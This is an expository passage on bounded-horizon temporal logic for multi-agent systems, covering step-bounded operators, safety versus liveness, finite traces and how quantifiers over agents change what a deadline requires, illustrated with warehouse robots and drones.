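# Bounded-horizon temporal specifications for multi-agent systems: checking whether a property holds within k steps

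## What a bounded temporal specification says about a team of agents

A bounded temporal specification is a formal statement that something must happen, or must not happen, within a stated number of steps. For example, it might require that robot A reach the dock within 6 steps, or that no two drones come closer than a metre during the first 50 steps. Computer scientists write these specifications in temporal logic, a family of notations for describing when things are true, so that a program can check whether a system meets them. The notations developed alongside work on distributed and real-time software, and researchers have more recently applied them to teams of robots, vehicles and other agents trained with machine learning.

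### Agents, policies and runs

An agent is one decision-maker in a system, such as one robot among several in a warehouse. Its policy maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action, and nowadays the policy is often a trained neural network. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, describe the loop between such agents and their surroundings with three relations. In slightly simplified notation, with x(t) for the state of the environment at step t:

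- obs_i(t) = o_i(x(t)). Agent i observes some function of the state, often only a part of it.
- a_i(t) = α_i(observations of agent i up to step t). The policy α_i turns that history into an action.
- x(t+1) ∈ τ(x(t), a_1(t), …, a_s(t)). The environment moves to one of the states that the present state and the actions of all s agents allow.

The last line uses "∈" because τ returns a set of possible next states. Wheels slip and people walk through warehouses, so the same team with the same policies can go through many different histories from one starting position.

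The joint state at a given step is the state of the environment and the contents of each agent's memory. A run, or trace, is the sequence of joint states, numbered from step 0, that results when the agents act. A step is one advance of the model's clock. The modeller chooses what a step represents, for example a twentieth of a second of motor control or a full round of messages.

An atomic proposition is a statement that is true or false of a single joint state. In Hosseini and colleagues' work, each one is a linear inequality over the numbers that describe the environment. If the dock is a rectangle on the floor plan, "robot A is at the dock" takes four such inequalities joined by "and", one for each side. Their atoms leave out the agents' internal memory (they remark that adding it would be trivial), so a specification constrains the robots' effects on the environment but not what their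 networks compute.

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) contrasts systems that engineers program directly with components that training synthesises from data. In a hand-written controller, a reviewer can find the line that sends the robot to the dock when its battery runs low, and can argue from that line. A trained network has no such line because nobody wrote down its rules, so a reviewer checking whether the robot will dock in time has to work from the network's actions and the states that follow from them.

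A mature technique checks the network one decision at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, illustrate it with a navigation policy that chooses between forward, left and right. The checker proves that the policy never chooses "forward" for any sensor reading compatible with an obstacle straight ahead, allowing for bounded noise. But a policy also determines which states it will face next, so small errors compound, and a policy that is robust at each step can still end up somewhere unsafe after many steps. Test runs catch some of these failures, but Marzari and colleagues point out that testing alone cannot rule out the rare ones. With several agents, there is also the risk that two robots that each drive sensibly will meet head-on in a corridor. The survey leaves open the question of when checking the agents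 one at a time is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

### Eventually, always, until, and their bounded versions

Temporal logic combines atomic propositions into statements about whole runs. It mainly uses three operators. F p ("eventually p") holds if p is true at some step, now or later. G p ("always p") holds if p is true at every step from now on. p U q ("p until q") holds if q is true at some step, now or later, and p is true at every step from now until then.

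None of these properties has a deadline. A robot that docks after ten million steps satisfies "eventually at the dock", just as one that docks after two does. Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues (2017) note in *Timed Temporal Logics* that untimed logics can express the order of events but not the time between them. Their example of a requirement these logics cannot express is that a repair must follow every problem within five minutes.

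The bounded operators supply the distance by putting a number k, the step bound, on the operator:

- F≤k p holds if p is true at one or more of the steps 0 to k.
- G≤k p holds if p is true at every step from 0 to k.
- p U≤k q holds if q is true at some step i no later than k, and p is true at every step before i.

With a fixed k, these operators are only abbreviations. Write X p for "p holds after one more step" and X^i p for "p holds after i more steps". Then

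F≤k p = p or X p or X² p or … or X^k p,

that is, p now, or p after 1 step, and so on up to k steps. G≤k p is the same list with "and" in place of "or". The list has k+1 entries, so "within 6 steps" covers seven joint states. Bounded until unfolds in the same way, and Akintunde and colleagues define it by recursion: p U≤k q holds if q holds now, or if p holds now and p U≤(k−1) q holds after one step. Each unfolding uses up one unit of the bound, and at zero only q itself is left.

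This example uses three robots, A, B and C. The first table shows which robots are at the dock at each step from 0 to 6.

| At the dock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| B | – | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| C | – | – | – | – | – | yes | – |

The second table records at which steps each robot is on guard at the gate.

| On guard | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
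|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| B | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The formula F≤4 dock_B means "B is at the dock within 4 steps". It is true because row B of the first table, blank at steps 0 to 3, has a "yes" at step 4, the last step allowed. With a bound of 3 it would be false. The formula G≤6 guard_A means "A is on guard throughout steps 0 to 6". It is false because row A of the second table has a gap at step 3, and nothing A does afterwards can change that. G≤2 guard_A is true because the gap comes after step 2.

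An until formula takes two propositions. Suppose B must carry a crate until B docks. We write this as carrying_B U≤4 dock_B. If B docks at step 4, the formula is true as long as B was carrying the crate at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3, whether or not B still has it at step 4.

F≤k and G≤k are two sides of one idea. To deny that p holds at some step from 0 to k is to affirm that "not p" holds at all of them. Hence

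G≤k p = not F≤k (not p).

In the example, A is off guard at step 3, so F≤6 (not guard_A) is true and G≤6 guard_A is false. The equation is useful because a procedure that searches for one bad step within the bound also determines whether every step within the bound is good.

When one temporal operator is nested inside another, the inner operator's window starts at the step where it is evaluated. In G≤6 (request → F≤4 reply), where the arrow means "if … then", a new four-step window starts at each request. A request at step 6 can be answered as late as step 10, so checking the formula can require a run up to step 10, even though its largest bound is 6.

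Definitions differ on whether the present step counts. In those above, it does. Hosseini and colleagues expand bounded "eventually" and "always" from step 1, but their bounded until starts at step 0. Normally F≤k p and "true U≤k p" mean the same thing. Under their expansions, if p means "the robot is at the dock", a robot that is there at step 0 and then leaves for good satisfies "true U≤k p" but not F≤k p. (Their until expansion appears twice. The first version has its two arguments swapped, and the one in the proof of their Theorem 3 is correct.) Akintunde and colleagues build bounded safety out of "safe after 1 step" up to "safe after k steps", which on a plain reading leaves the starting state unconstrained. Bouyer and colleagues use an until that puts no condition on the present moment, and they rightly call the choice arbitrary. But conventions that differ by one step give opposite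 verdicts when the event falls at the edge of the window, so it is worth checking which convention each paper uses before comparing results.

### Where step bounds came from

Amir Pnueli proposed untimed temporal logic for reasoning about programs in 1977. People working on real-time systems needed to express deadlines, and in 1990 Koymans published metric temporal logic, which adds a distance function on time to the model and lets each operator have a quantitative time limit. Time in this logic need not advance in whole steps, but when it is real-valued, no algorithm can check systems against arbitrary formulas, as Bouyer and colleagues report.

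*Quantitative temporal reasoning* (Emerson, Mok, Sistla and Srinivasan, 1992) presents RTCTL, or real-time computation tree logic, whose bounds count transitions. RTCTL extends CTL, a logic in which every temporal operator comes with a path quantifier, either A for "on all possible runs" or E for "on at least one". AF≤4 p therefore means that every run reaches p within 4 steps, and EF≤4 p means that at least one run does. A and E refer to the number of runs, not the number of robots that must reach p. The checking algorithm for RTCTL takes time linear in the size of the formula and in the size of the model, but models of teams are huge. Three robots on a floor of 100 cells have a million joint positions if they may share cells.

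RTCTL has been implemented in working tools, including NuSMV, a model checker (a program that checks a system's possible runs against a formula). NuSMV's *Real Time CTL Specifications and Computations* gives a syntax in which each transition takes one unit of time and each bounded operator takes a range m..n. The lower end of the range lets a formula say "not too early". In the first table, for example, A is at the dock within steps 0 to 6, but not within steps 3 to 6. A typical formula, from NuSMV's *Bounded CTL*, is AG (α → AF^{0..4} β), which means that on every run each α leads to a β within 4 steps. NuSMV can also compute the shortest and longest delay between two conditions, which is useful when the user has no particular bound in mind. *Parametric Quantitative Temporal Reasoning*, by Emerson and Trefler, goes further by allowing variables in place of the numbers in the formula.

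Hansson and Jonsson's probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), published in journal form in 1994, added thresholds on the probability that a run meets a deadline. Their standard example requires that service follow a request within 2 seconds with probability at least 98 percent. They model the system as a discrete-time Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for its successors. For robots on slippery floors, a probability threshold is often more sensible than requiring every possible run to meet the deadline, since the wheels may slip at every step in some runs.

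RTCTL inspired Akintunde and colleagues' bounded logic for neural agents. They used a bound not only to express deadlines but also to make the verification problem decidable. They proved that without a bound, no algorithm can decide in general whether such an agent eventually reaches a given condition on all runs, even in a deterministic environment, because the numbers in the state can encode the memory of an arbitrary computer program. With a bound, an algorithm can decide the question. Their systems contain a single agent without memory. Hosseini and colleagues proved the corresponding result for teams of agents with memory, provided that piecewise-linear constraints describe the whole system.

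### Three choices in every specification

Suppose a warehouse manager says that the robots should get to the dock soon. To turn this into a formula, we first have to decide what must happen. Passing through the dock at least once within k steps is F≤k dock, while arriving within k steps and then staying for m more steps is F≤k G≤m dock. No robot in the first table satisfies the second formula for any m of 1 or more within the recorded steps.

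A formula must also specify which agents the event has to happen to, even though English plurals leave this open. The manager may have meant robot A in particular, any one robot, each robot in its own time, or all of them at the same moment.

The last choice is the deadline. If "soon" means within 4 steps, A and B are on time and C is late, but if it means within 5, all three are on time. The number has to be based on how long a step lasts in the job and the consequences of a robot being late, because nothing in the logic makes either number correct.

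## How a deadline changes safety and liveness requirements

A robot that has not docked by step 4 has violated the requirement F≤4 dock, whatever it does later. Without the deadline, no finite observation can show a violation, because a robot that has spent a million steps away from the dock may still reach it at the next one. The deadline therefore turns a liveness property into a safety property. The two kinds of property need different methods of proof, and a finite test can reveal a violation only of the safety property.

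### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the distinction between safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In one of his examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them and a consumer takes them out. One safety property here is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. Safety and liveness generalise partial correctness (the program never stops with a wrong answer) and termination (it does stop), which people already proved for programs that run once and stop. Lamport later explained that he had to generalise both ideas because few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to terminate.

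The exact definitions came later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set P of infinite runs, namely the runs that satisfy it. If a run stops, they extend it by repeating its last state for ever. Write σ for an infinite run, σ_i for its first i states, α for any finite run and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

- P is a safety property if, whenever σ is not in P, there is some i such that σ_i followed by β is outside P for every β.
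- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that α followed by β is in P.

"No two robots ever share a cell" is a safety property, because once two robots share a cell, no continuation makes the run acceptable again, and the step at which it failed can be identified. "Robot A eventually docks" is a liveness property, because any finite history without a docking still has a continuation with one. That continuation can be any sequence of states, including one the real robots could never produce, so the classification depends only on the requirement and not on the system that has to meet it. If A's motor burns out at step 3, for example, a later docking is still possible under the definition.

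Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider give the example of p U q ("p until q"), which combines the safety property that p does not fail before q holds with the liveness property that q eventually holds. They prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They also observe that the only property in both classes is the set of all runs, which no run can violate.

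The proofs differ too. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. Lamport used one to prove that the number of messages in the buffer always stays between 0 and b. A liveness proof typically uses a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of cells between a robot and the dock. Liveness proofs also need an assumption that safety proofs can do without. Lamport's model allowed runs in which one process took every turn and the other never moved. Such runs do not violate the buffer property, but he had to exclude them before he could prove that anything must happen.

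### Why "eventually, within k steps" is a safety property

If A has been away from the dock at every step from 0 to n, adding one more state in which A is at the dock makes the whole run satisfy F dock_A. This works for any n, so no finite run violates the formula.

The formula F≤4 dock_A means that A is at the dock at one or more of steps 0 to 4. If A has been away at steps 0 to 3, the run can still satisfy the formula at step 4. If A is away at step 4 too, every continuation violates the formula, because it doesn't depend on any later state. In general, a run violates F≤k p exactly when p is false at steps 0 to k, and every continuation of those k+1 joint states then violates it too. This makes F≤k p a safety property, where the bad event is the deadline passing without p. Bounded until is also a safety property, because the deadline turns its liveness half into safety and its other half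 was already safety.

A step bound also allows a finite run to confirm a requirement. The table assumes that p can be true or false at each step.

| Formula | When a finite run can establish it | When a finite run can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| F p | at the first step with p | never |
| G p | never | at the first step without p |
| F≤k p | at the first step with p, up to step k | at step k |
| G≤k p | at step k | at the first step without p, up to step k |

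Under a deadline of k steps, success at step k+1 counts as failure. Robot C in the earlier example docks at step 5, so it violates F≤4 dock_C just as a robot that never docks would. The formula does not record how late C was. In *From Liveness to Promptness*, Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi raise practical objections to specifying a numerical bound. The right bound may depend on a system that does not exist yet, it may change whenever the system changes, and a very large bound can make the machine representation of the requirement very large. For example, if engineers retrain a policy to steer round a new shelf and the trip now takes one step longer, F≤k dock may fail while F dock is unaffected. The paper also reports that designers often write the unbounded formula as a stand-in for a bounded one whose number they do not know.

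A deadline makes "eventually" stronger, because any run that satisfies F≤k p also satisfies F p. It makes "always" weaker, because G≤k p follows from G p but not the other way round. For example, two drones closing on each other at constant speed can satisfy G≤50 (no collision) and collide at step 51. Finding no violation within k steps doesn't establish anything about step k+1 without a further argument, such as an invariant. Akintunde and colleagues justify bounded checks by their usefulness for finding shallow bugs, meaning malfunctions that appear within a few steps of the start, and note that bugs often do appear early in practice. That is a good reason to run the check, but it gives much less reason to trust a system that passes.

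### Requiring some bound without naming it

A requirement that some bound exist, without fixing its value, falls between "within 4 steps" and "at some time".

In some cases, a formula without a deadline already guarantees that the property holds within a bounded number of steps. Suppose a system has n states and every run reaches p, so AF p holds. If some run avoided p from step 0 to step n, it would make n+1 visits to n states and so visit some state twice. The system could then repeat that loop forever and never reach p, which contradicts AF p. Hence AF≤n p also holds. Kupferman and colleagues recall this argument for CTL.

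They then show that it fails in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs and allows "eventually" to apply to a whole temporal formula. In warehouse terms, their three-state counterexample is a robot that starts at the dock and may leave it once, for a single step, before returning for good. Every run satisfies F G dock, "eventually always at the dock", because the robot either never leaves or comes back and stays. But the robot can leave at any time, so for every k there is a run in which it is away after step k, and this run violates F≤k G dock.

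They fix this by adding an operator, "promptly". A system satisfies a formula containing it if, for some single number k, all of the system's runs satisfy the formula with each "promptly" replaced by F≤k. The robot that may wander off once fails "promptly always at the dock" even though it satisfies F G dock.

Formulas containing "promptly p" can be checked without searching for k by adding an artificial label that colours each step red or green and changes colour infinitely often. "Promptly p" is then replaced by the requirement that p come true within two blocks of colour. If every block lasts at most k steps, p comes true within 2k steps. Because the system has finitely many states, the blocks can be kept from growing without limit. Checking a system against these formulas is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL. When a bound exists, it may be linear in the size of the system and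 exponential in the size of the formula, so a positive answer could still mean a very long wait.

These arguments do not apply to environments with real-valued states, where neural agents usually operate. For example, suppose a drone's distance from a balance point doubles at every step, and the drone can start at any distance greater than 0 and up to 1 metre. It eventually gets at least 1 metre from the balance point wherever it starts. But a start at 2^−n metres takes n steps, so no single k is enough for every start.

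Alur and Henzinger, in *Finitary Fairness*, applied a similar idea to the assumption about taking turns that liveness proofs need. Ordinary fairness says that no process waits for ever. Suppose that robots A and B share a corridor and the turns go

A B A A B A A A B A A A A B …

B always gets another turn, so the schedule is fair, but each wait is longer than the one before. Alur and Henzinger call a schedule k-bounded if neither side ever gets more than k turns in a row. Finitary fairness requires each run to be k-bounded for some unknown k, which excludes this schedule. Finitary fairness is still a liveness property. The robots could start alternating after any finite sequence of turns, so no finite observation can show that a run violates it.

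Their bound may differ from run to run, whereas "promptly" needs one bound for the whole system. Promptness can matter even on a single run, because "every request promptly gets a reply" starts a new wait at every request. If B makes a request just after each of its turns and its next turn is the reply, the schedule above is a single run in which every wait is finite but no bound covers them all. Kupferman and colleagues say that promptness plays no role on a single run, because an eventuality that comes true does so after some definite wait. This is right for an eventuality evaluated once, but too strong for one evaluated at every request.

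It is often reasonable to assume that a machine has some bound, without naming it. Alur and Henzinger point out that any fair scheduler with finite memory is bounded, and so are processors whose speeds stay within fixed limits, even if nobody knows the limits. Under ordinary fairness, processes that communicate without timing guarantees cannot be sure of reaching agreement if one of them may fail, as Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985. Under finitary fairness, Alur and Henzinger give a method of agreement that tolerates any number of failures. They note, however, that the assumption does not fit randomised schedulers, because if a coin toss decides which process goes next, streaks of every length eventually occur with probability 1.

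Requiring only that some bound exists is of limited use to the warehouse manager. This rules out waits that grow without limit, but a robot that always docks within nine million steps satisfies it.

### Common patterns

Most bounded requirements on agents take one of a few forms. In the table, "bad", "goal", "request" and "reply" stand for any atomic propositions.

| Pattern | Formula | Plain reading | Agent example |
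|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid for k steps | G≤k (not bad) | bad is false at every step from 0 to k | No two drones come within a metre of each other during steps 0 to 50. |
| Reach within k | F≤k goal | goal is true at one or more of the steps 0 to k | Robot A reaches the dock within 6 steps. |
| Reach while avoiding | (not bad) U≤k goal | goal comes within k steps, and bad is false at every step before it | Robot A reaches the dock within 6 steps without first entering the loading bay. |
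| Respond within k | G (request → F≤k reply) | each request has a reply at the same step or one of the next k | Whenever B asks for the corridor, A gives way within 4 steps. |
| Reach and then stay | F≤k G≤m goal | within k steps, a stretch begins in which goal holds for m+1 steps running | The drones get into formation within 20 steps and hold it for 10 more. |

All five are safety properties, although two need some care. The response pattern has an unbounded G on the outside. A run violates it if a request gets no reply within k steps, and a finite part of the run is enough to show this, so the pattern is a safety property. But no finite run can establish that the pattern holds, because another request may always come. A checker that works only with finite runs therefore has to bound the outer operator as well, as in the earlier example G≤6 (request → F≤4 reply).

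The formula F≤k G goal requires a robot to reach the goal within k steps and stay there permanently. This is equivalent to requiring that goal holds at every step from k onwards, because a robot that has arrived for good by step k is there from then on. The simplification fails when the required stay is finite. Under F≤k G≤m goal, a robot may arrive at step 2, stay for the required m steps, and be somewhere else by step k. Hosseini and colleagues call this kind of requirement stability and give it as an example of the nested properties their verifier handles.

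A "reach while avoiding" formula rules out bad states only before the step at which the goal is reached. A robot that reaches the dock within k steps and first collides with another robot on arrival therefore satisfies (not collision) U≤k dock. If the arrival must also be collision-free, the formula should be (not collision) U≤k (dock and not collision).

Some ordering requirements need no deadline. Patrizi's *Reasoning Agents* lists patterns from Declare, a constraint language for business processes, including precedence, which says that b may happen only if a has happened before. Its formula is (not b) W a, where W, "weak until", does not require its second argument ever to come true. "B does not enter the corridor before A has given permission" has this form. It is a safety property, and it holds if A never gives permission and B never enters. Declare's response pattern, G (a → F b), requires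 b to happen eventually whenever a happens, so it needs a step bound before a finite run can refute it.

### Runs that end

The definitions so far assume infinite runs. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) also treats each trace of a team of learning agents as an infinite path, but recorded episodes are finite.

One approach is to change the meaning of the operators. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study LTLf, which keeps the formulas of LTL but interprets them over finite runs. F p then means that p holds at some step before the run is over, and G p means that p holds at every step up to the last. The end of the run acts as an implicit deadline. Deciding whether some finite run satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete, as in ordinary LTL.

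A deadline can make two different requirements equivalent. On infinite runs, G F dock requires a robot to keep coming back to the dock, and F G dock requires it to eventually stay there. On a finite run, both require only that the robot be at the dock at the last step, because no steps follow it and "later" and "from now on" can then refer only to that step. A patrolling robot therefore satisfies the patrol requirement even if its only visit to the dock is at the last step.

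Unfolding bounded operators also needs care when a run can end before the bound. In LTLf, X p ("p holds after one more step") is false at the last step, since there is no next step. Suppose an episode ends at step 3 and the bound is 6. If the robot has not docked, F≤6 dock is false, because the terms for steps 4 to 6 are all false. If the robot has been on guard throughout, unfolding G≤6 as "on guard now, and after 1 step, and so on up to 6 steps" gives false for the same reason. But defining G≤6 as "not F≤6 (not on guard)" gives true, even though the two definitions agree on infinite runs. Finite-run logics avoid this conflict by using a weak "next" for G≤k, which is true when no next step exists.

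Another approach is to pad the finite run into an infinite one, but the result can depend on the padding. A common method repeats a special "end" event forever and makes all other propositions false. In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali studied when this gives the right answer, and they report that earlier literature had wrongly assumed that it does in general. For example, a robot that was on guard for the whole episode fails "always on guard" as soon as the padding starts. Repeating the last state, as Alpern and Schneider do, avoids that error, but a robot that reaches the dock on the last step would then get credit for a ten-step stay that never took place.

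All of this assumes that the episode has ended, but often an episode cap has only cut the recording short. In the earlier example, robot B docks at step 4. With a cap at step 3, the recording shows B away from the dock at steps 0 to 3, and F≤4 dock_B is undecided, since one continuation satisfies it and another violates it. Scoring the run as a failure would count the cap against the policy. Scoring G≤6 guard_B as a success after 3 clean steps would also be wrong, because a later step could still violate it. Monitoring tools can report such verdicts as open, as a later section explains. A cut-off run can still settle some cases. If B had docked at step 2, F≤4 dock_B would be true whatever happened after the cap.

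Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, encountered this problem with language-model agents that call software tools. Each tool call is a step, and one of their example rules is G (search → F cite), meaning that a citation must eventually follow every search. Their system can block a proposed call that breaks a rule before it executes. It cannot enforce "eventually" this way, because the agent could always cite later, so it checks such rules after the run ends. If the rule required a citation within k calls of a search, the system could block the kth call if no citation had been made and that call was not one. Their test runs were limited to 10d + 10 tool calls at difficulty level d, so "eventually" had a deadline there too, although the formula did not include it.

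### An implication under "eventually"

Suppose someone wants to say that requests get replies, and writes

F (request → F reply).

The formula reads almost like the English sentence "eventually, if there is a request, there will be a reply". In one example run, B asks for the corridor at step 2 and A replies at step 7.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – | – |
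| Reply | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes |

An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. There is no request at step 0, so "request → F reply" is true at step 0. The outer F needs only one such step, so the whole formula is true before B has asked for anything. The formula is still true if we delete the reply at step 7.

"Request → F reply" means "no request, or F reply", so F(request → F reply) means "at some step there is no request, or at some step there is a reply". It is violated only if there is a request at every step and never a reply. The formula is therefore equivalent to (G request) → (F reply), which is unlikely to be the property anyone wants to check for a corridor. A property in the drone study that a later section examines has the same form.

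What the writer meant was probably

G (request → F≤4 reply).

Because G is the outermost operator, the implication must hold at every step. It holds at steps 0 and 1 because there is no request. Step 2 contains a request, whose window covers steps 2 to 6. No reply occurs in that window, so the run violates the formula, and an observer knows this at step 6. Without the bound, G (request → F reply) is true on this run because of the reply at step 7, and no observer could refute it from a finite run.

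Specifying that at least one request occurs and gets a reply also requires changing the connective, which gives F (request and F reply). Usually, "if … then" belongs under "always" and "and" belongs under "eventually". The opposite mistake, G (request and F reply), requires a request at every step.

The corrected formula still accepts some runs that its writer may want to reject. One reply can serve several requests, so if B asks at steps 1, 2 and 3 and A replies once at step 4, all three count as answered. A reply at the same step as the request also counts, so if "reply" stands for a signal that is always on, no request ever has to wait. Writing G (request → X F≤3 reply) starts the window one step later and still ends it 4 steps after the request. A run with no requests satisfies every version of the formula, so a perfect score on test runs is weak evidence without a count of the requests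 in them.

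## Every agent or some agent: what the quantifier and its position require

In a formula for a team, the quantifier over agents determines which robots must meet a deadline and whether they must meet it together. Here ∀i means "for every agent i", ∃i means "for at least one agent i", and dock_i means that agent i is at the dock. Moving the quantifier across F≤k can change what the formula requires.

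### Four readings of one deadline

In the earlier dock table, robot A is at the dock only at step 2, B only at step 4 and C only at step 5. A quantifier and F≤k can combine into four formulas, and this run does not satisfy all of them.

| Formula | Plain reading | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀i F≤k dock_i | Each robot docks by step k, perhaps at different steps. | false | true |
| F≤k ∀i dock_i | At some step up to k, all the robots are at the dock together. | false | false |
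| ∃i F≤k dock_i | Some robot docks by step k. | true | true |
| F≤k ∃i dock_i | At some step up to k, some robot is at the dock. | true | true |

With k = 4, C docks too late, so the requirement that every robot dock in time fails, but the requirement that some robot dock in time holds because A does. With k = 5, every robot docks in time, but they don't all dock at the same step.

The two formulas with ∃i are true on the same runs. A run can be drawn as a grid with one row per robot and one column for each step from 0 to k, with a "yes" wherever a robot is at the dock. ∃i F≤k dock_i is true if some row contains a "yes", and F≤k ∃i dock_i is true if some column contains one. Both conditions hold exactly when there is a "yes" somewhere in the grid.

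The two formulas with ∀i are not equivalent. F≤k ∀i dock_i requires a column with a "yes" in every cell. Such a column puts a "yes" in every row, so ∀i F≤k dock_i follows. The converse fails on the dock run with k = 5, where every row has a "yes" but no column has more than one.

The difference disappears if p stays true for each agent once it becomes true. Suppose the atomic proposition is "robot i has docked at least once" instead of "robot i is at the dock". If each robot satisfies it by step k, all of them satisfy it at step k, so the formula with ∀i inside is also true. Anyone whose team fails the "together" formula should therefore check which of the two propositions the formula uses.

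The quantifier also determines which robot's arrival time matters for the deadline. On the dock run, "some robot docks by step k" is true from k = 2 on, when the first robot docks, and "each robot docks by step k" is true from k = 5 on, when the last one does. If a fourth robot joins and the others behave as before, the first requirement cannot get harder to meet and the second cannot get easier.

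### Always, until and requests

For G≤k the pattern is reversed. ∀i can move across G≤k freely, because ∀i G≤k p_i and G≤k ∀i p_i both require a "yes" in every cell of the grid. Moving ∃i across G≤k changes the meaning. ∃i G≤k p_i requires a row full of "yes" entries, meaning that one particular agent satisfies p at every step, while G≤k ∃i p_i requires only a "yes" in each column, which different agents can supply at different steps. A full row puts a "yes" in every column, so ∃i G≤k p_i implies G≤k ∃i p_i.

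The guard table from the same example shows that the converse fails. A is on guard at steps 0 to 2, B is on guard at steps 3 to 6, and C is never on guard. Someone is on guard at every step, so G≤6 ∃i guard_i is true, but no robot is on guard throughout, so ∃i G≤6 guard_i is false. The first formula is enough for guarding a gate, where the shift change at step 3 does no harm, but a job such as carrying a sealed sample that no robot may hand over requires the second form.

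Bounded until behaves like "always" in its first argument. Suppose C docks at step 5 and some robot is on guard at each of steps 0 to 4. Then (∃i guard_i) U≤5 dock_C is true. The formula ∃i (guard_i U≤5 dock_C) is false, because it requires the same robot to be on guard at all of those steps, and none is.

The same choice arises with requests. The formula G (request → F≤4 ∃i reply_i) lets any robot answer any request, while ∃i G (request → F≤4 reply_i) requires one robot to answer them all. A team that shares the work may satisfy only the first formula, which is often the one its designers intended.

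### Negation changes "every" to "some"

To deny that every agent does something is to say that at least one agent does not. Negation therefore exchanges ∀i and ∃i, just as it exchanges F≤k and G≤k. "No agent collides within k steps" is a requirement on every agent:

∀i G≤k (not collide_i).

Its violation is ∃i F≤k collide_i, a collision by one agent at one step.

| Requirement | Violation | What a counterexample contains |
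|---|---|---|
| ∀i G≤k p_i | ∃i F≤k (not p_i) | one agent without p at one step |
| ∀i F≤k p_i | ∃i G≤k (not p_i) | one agent without p at every step |
| F≤k ∀i p_i | G≤k ∃i (not p_i) | at every step, an agent without p, possibly a different one each time |
| ∃i F≤k p_i | ∀i G≤k (not p_i) | no agent with p at any step |

Mistakes are easy to make here because many checking procedures search for a violation, which requires negating the property. Suppose an engineer negates "no agent ever collides" and changes the temporal operator but forgets to change the quantifier. The procedure then searches for a run in which every agent collides. It will not report a run in which only one drone hits a wall, so the engineer may wrongly conclude that the team is safe.

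### Choosing a reading for a job

In an evacuation, every robot has to leave the building by the deadline, but they need not leave at the same moment, so the natural formula is ∀i F≤k out_i. (If a robot might go back in, "out at step k" is the better requirement.) One robot with a seized motor makes the formula false, and the verdict is the same as if no robot had moved. An engineer might try to excuse broken robots by writing

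∀i ((G≤k working_i) → F≤k out_i).

A robot that breaks down now satisfies the formula automatically, because the "if" part is false for it. If all the robots break down at step 0, the team gets a perfect score.

A rendezvous requires all the robots to be at the meeting point at the same step, as in F≤k ∀i at_meeting_point_i. If each robot stays there for only one step, a robot that runs one step late can make the rendezvous fail. If the plan keeps every robot there for m further steps, a robot that runs up to m steps late still overlaps with the others, provided the deadline allows for the delay.

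For a search, it is normally enough that one robot finds the missing person, so the formula is ∃i F≤k found_i. A team of ten satisfies it if one robot finds the person within k steps, even if the other nine never leave the base. A series of successful tests may therefore show only that one robot works, and if that robot fails on the real mission, the team must rely on robots that nobody has checked. It is sensible to report both the team's verdict and how many robots made progress.

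Coverage also requires a quantifier over locations. "Each location is visited by some robot within k steps" is ∀l ∃i F≤k at(i, l), where l ranges over locations. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a team can achieve this but no single member can. Two drones measure air pollution at four locations in Cracow, arranged in a two-by-two grid. They start together in one corner, can fly only north or east, and have enough battery for two moves. Each drone visits the start, one of the two middle locations and the far corner, so the two drones cover all four locations in 2 steps if they take different routes. The formula ∃i ∀l F≤2 at(i, l) is false on every run because it requires one drone to visit all four.

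Some specification languages build one of these readings into their atomic propositions. In *Counting Time Temporal Logic for Multi-Robot Path Planning in Finite Horizons*, Lv, Li and colleagues treat a proposition as true of the team when at least one robot satisfies it. "Eventually dock" then means that some robot docks, and "always not collision" means that no robot collides, so search and avoidance formulas have their usual readings without a quantifier. But if all robots share the proposition "dock", no formula can express that each robot docks. On the dock run, the team's "dock" is true at steps 2, 4 and 5. A run in which only A visits the dock, at those same steps, gives the team the same record, so every formula about docking has the same truth value on both runs. Giving each robot its own proposition, such as dock_A, solves this, but formulas must then name the robots.

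In Lv and colleagues' operators, "5-eventually a" means that a holds at five or more steps before the run ends. The 5 is easy to misread as a deadline or a count of robots. One robot that waits at a for five steps satisfies the formula, but five robots that visit a together for a single step do not.

### At least m of n agents

Many jobs need more than one agent but can tolerate a few failures. For these, *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay, 2018) uses [φ, m] to mean "at least m robots satisfy φ". In a team of n robots, m = 1 gives "some robot" and m = n gives "every robot".

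The position of a count matters too. Sahin and colleagues distinguish m robots doing something at the same time from m robots each doing it at some time. On the dock run, [F≤5 dock, 2] is true because at least two robots dock within 5 steps, but F≤5 [dock, 2] is false because no two robots are at the dock at the same step in that time. The two formulas are equivalent for m = 1, by the grid argument, and the second is stronger for any larger m.

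Negating a count changes the number. If it is false that at least m robots satisfy φ, then at most m−1 do, and the remaining n−m+1 or more do not. This gives Sahin and colleagues' rule:

not [φ, m] = [not φ, n+1−m].

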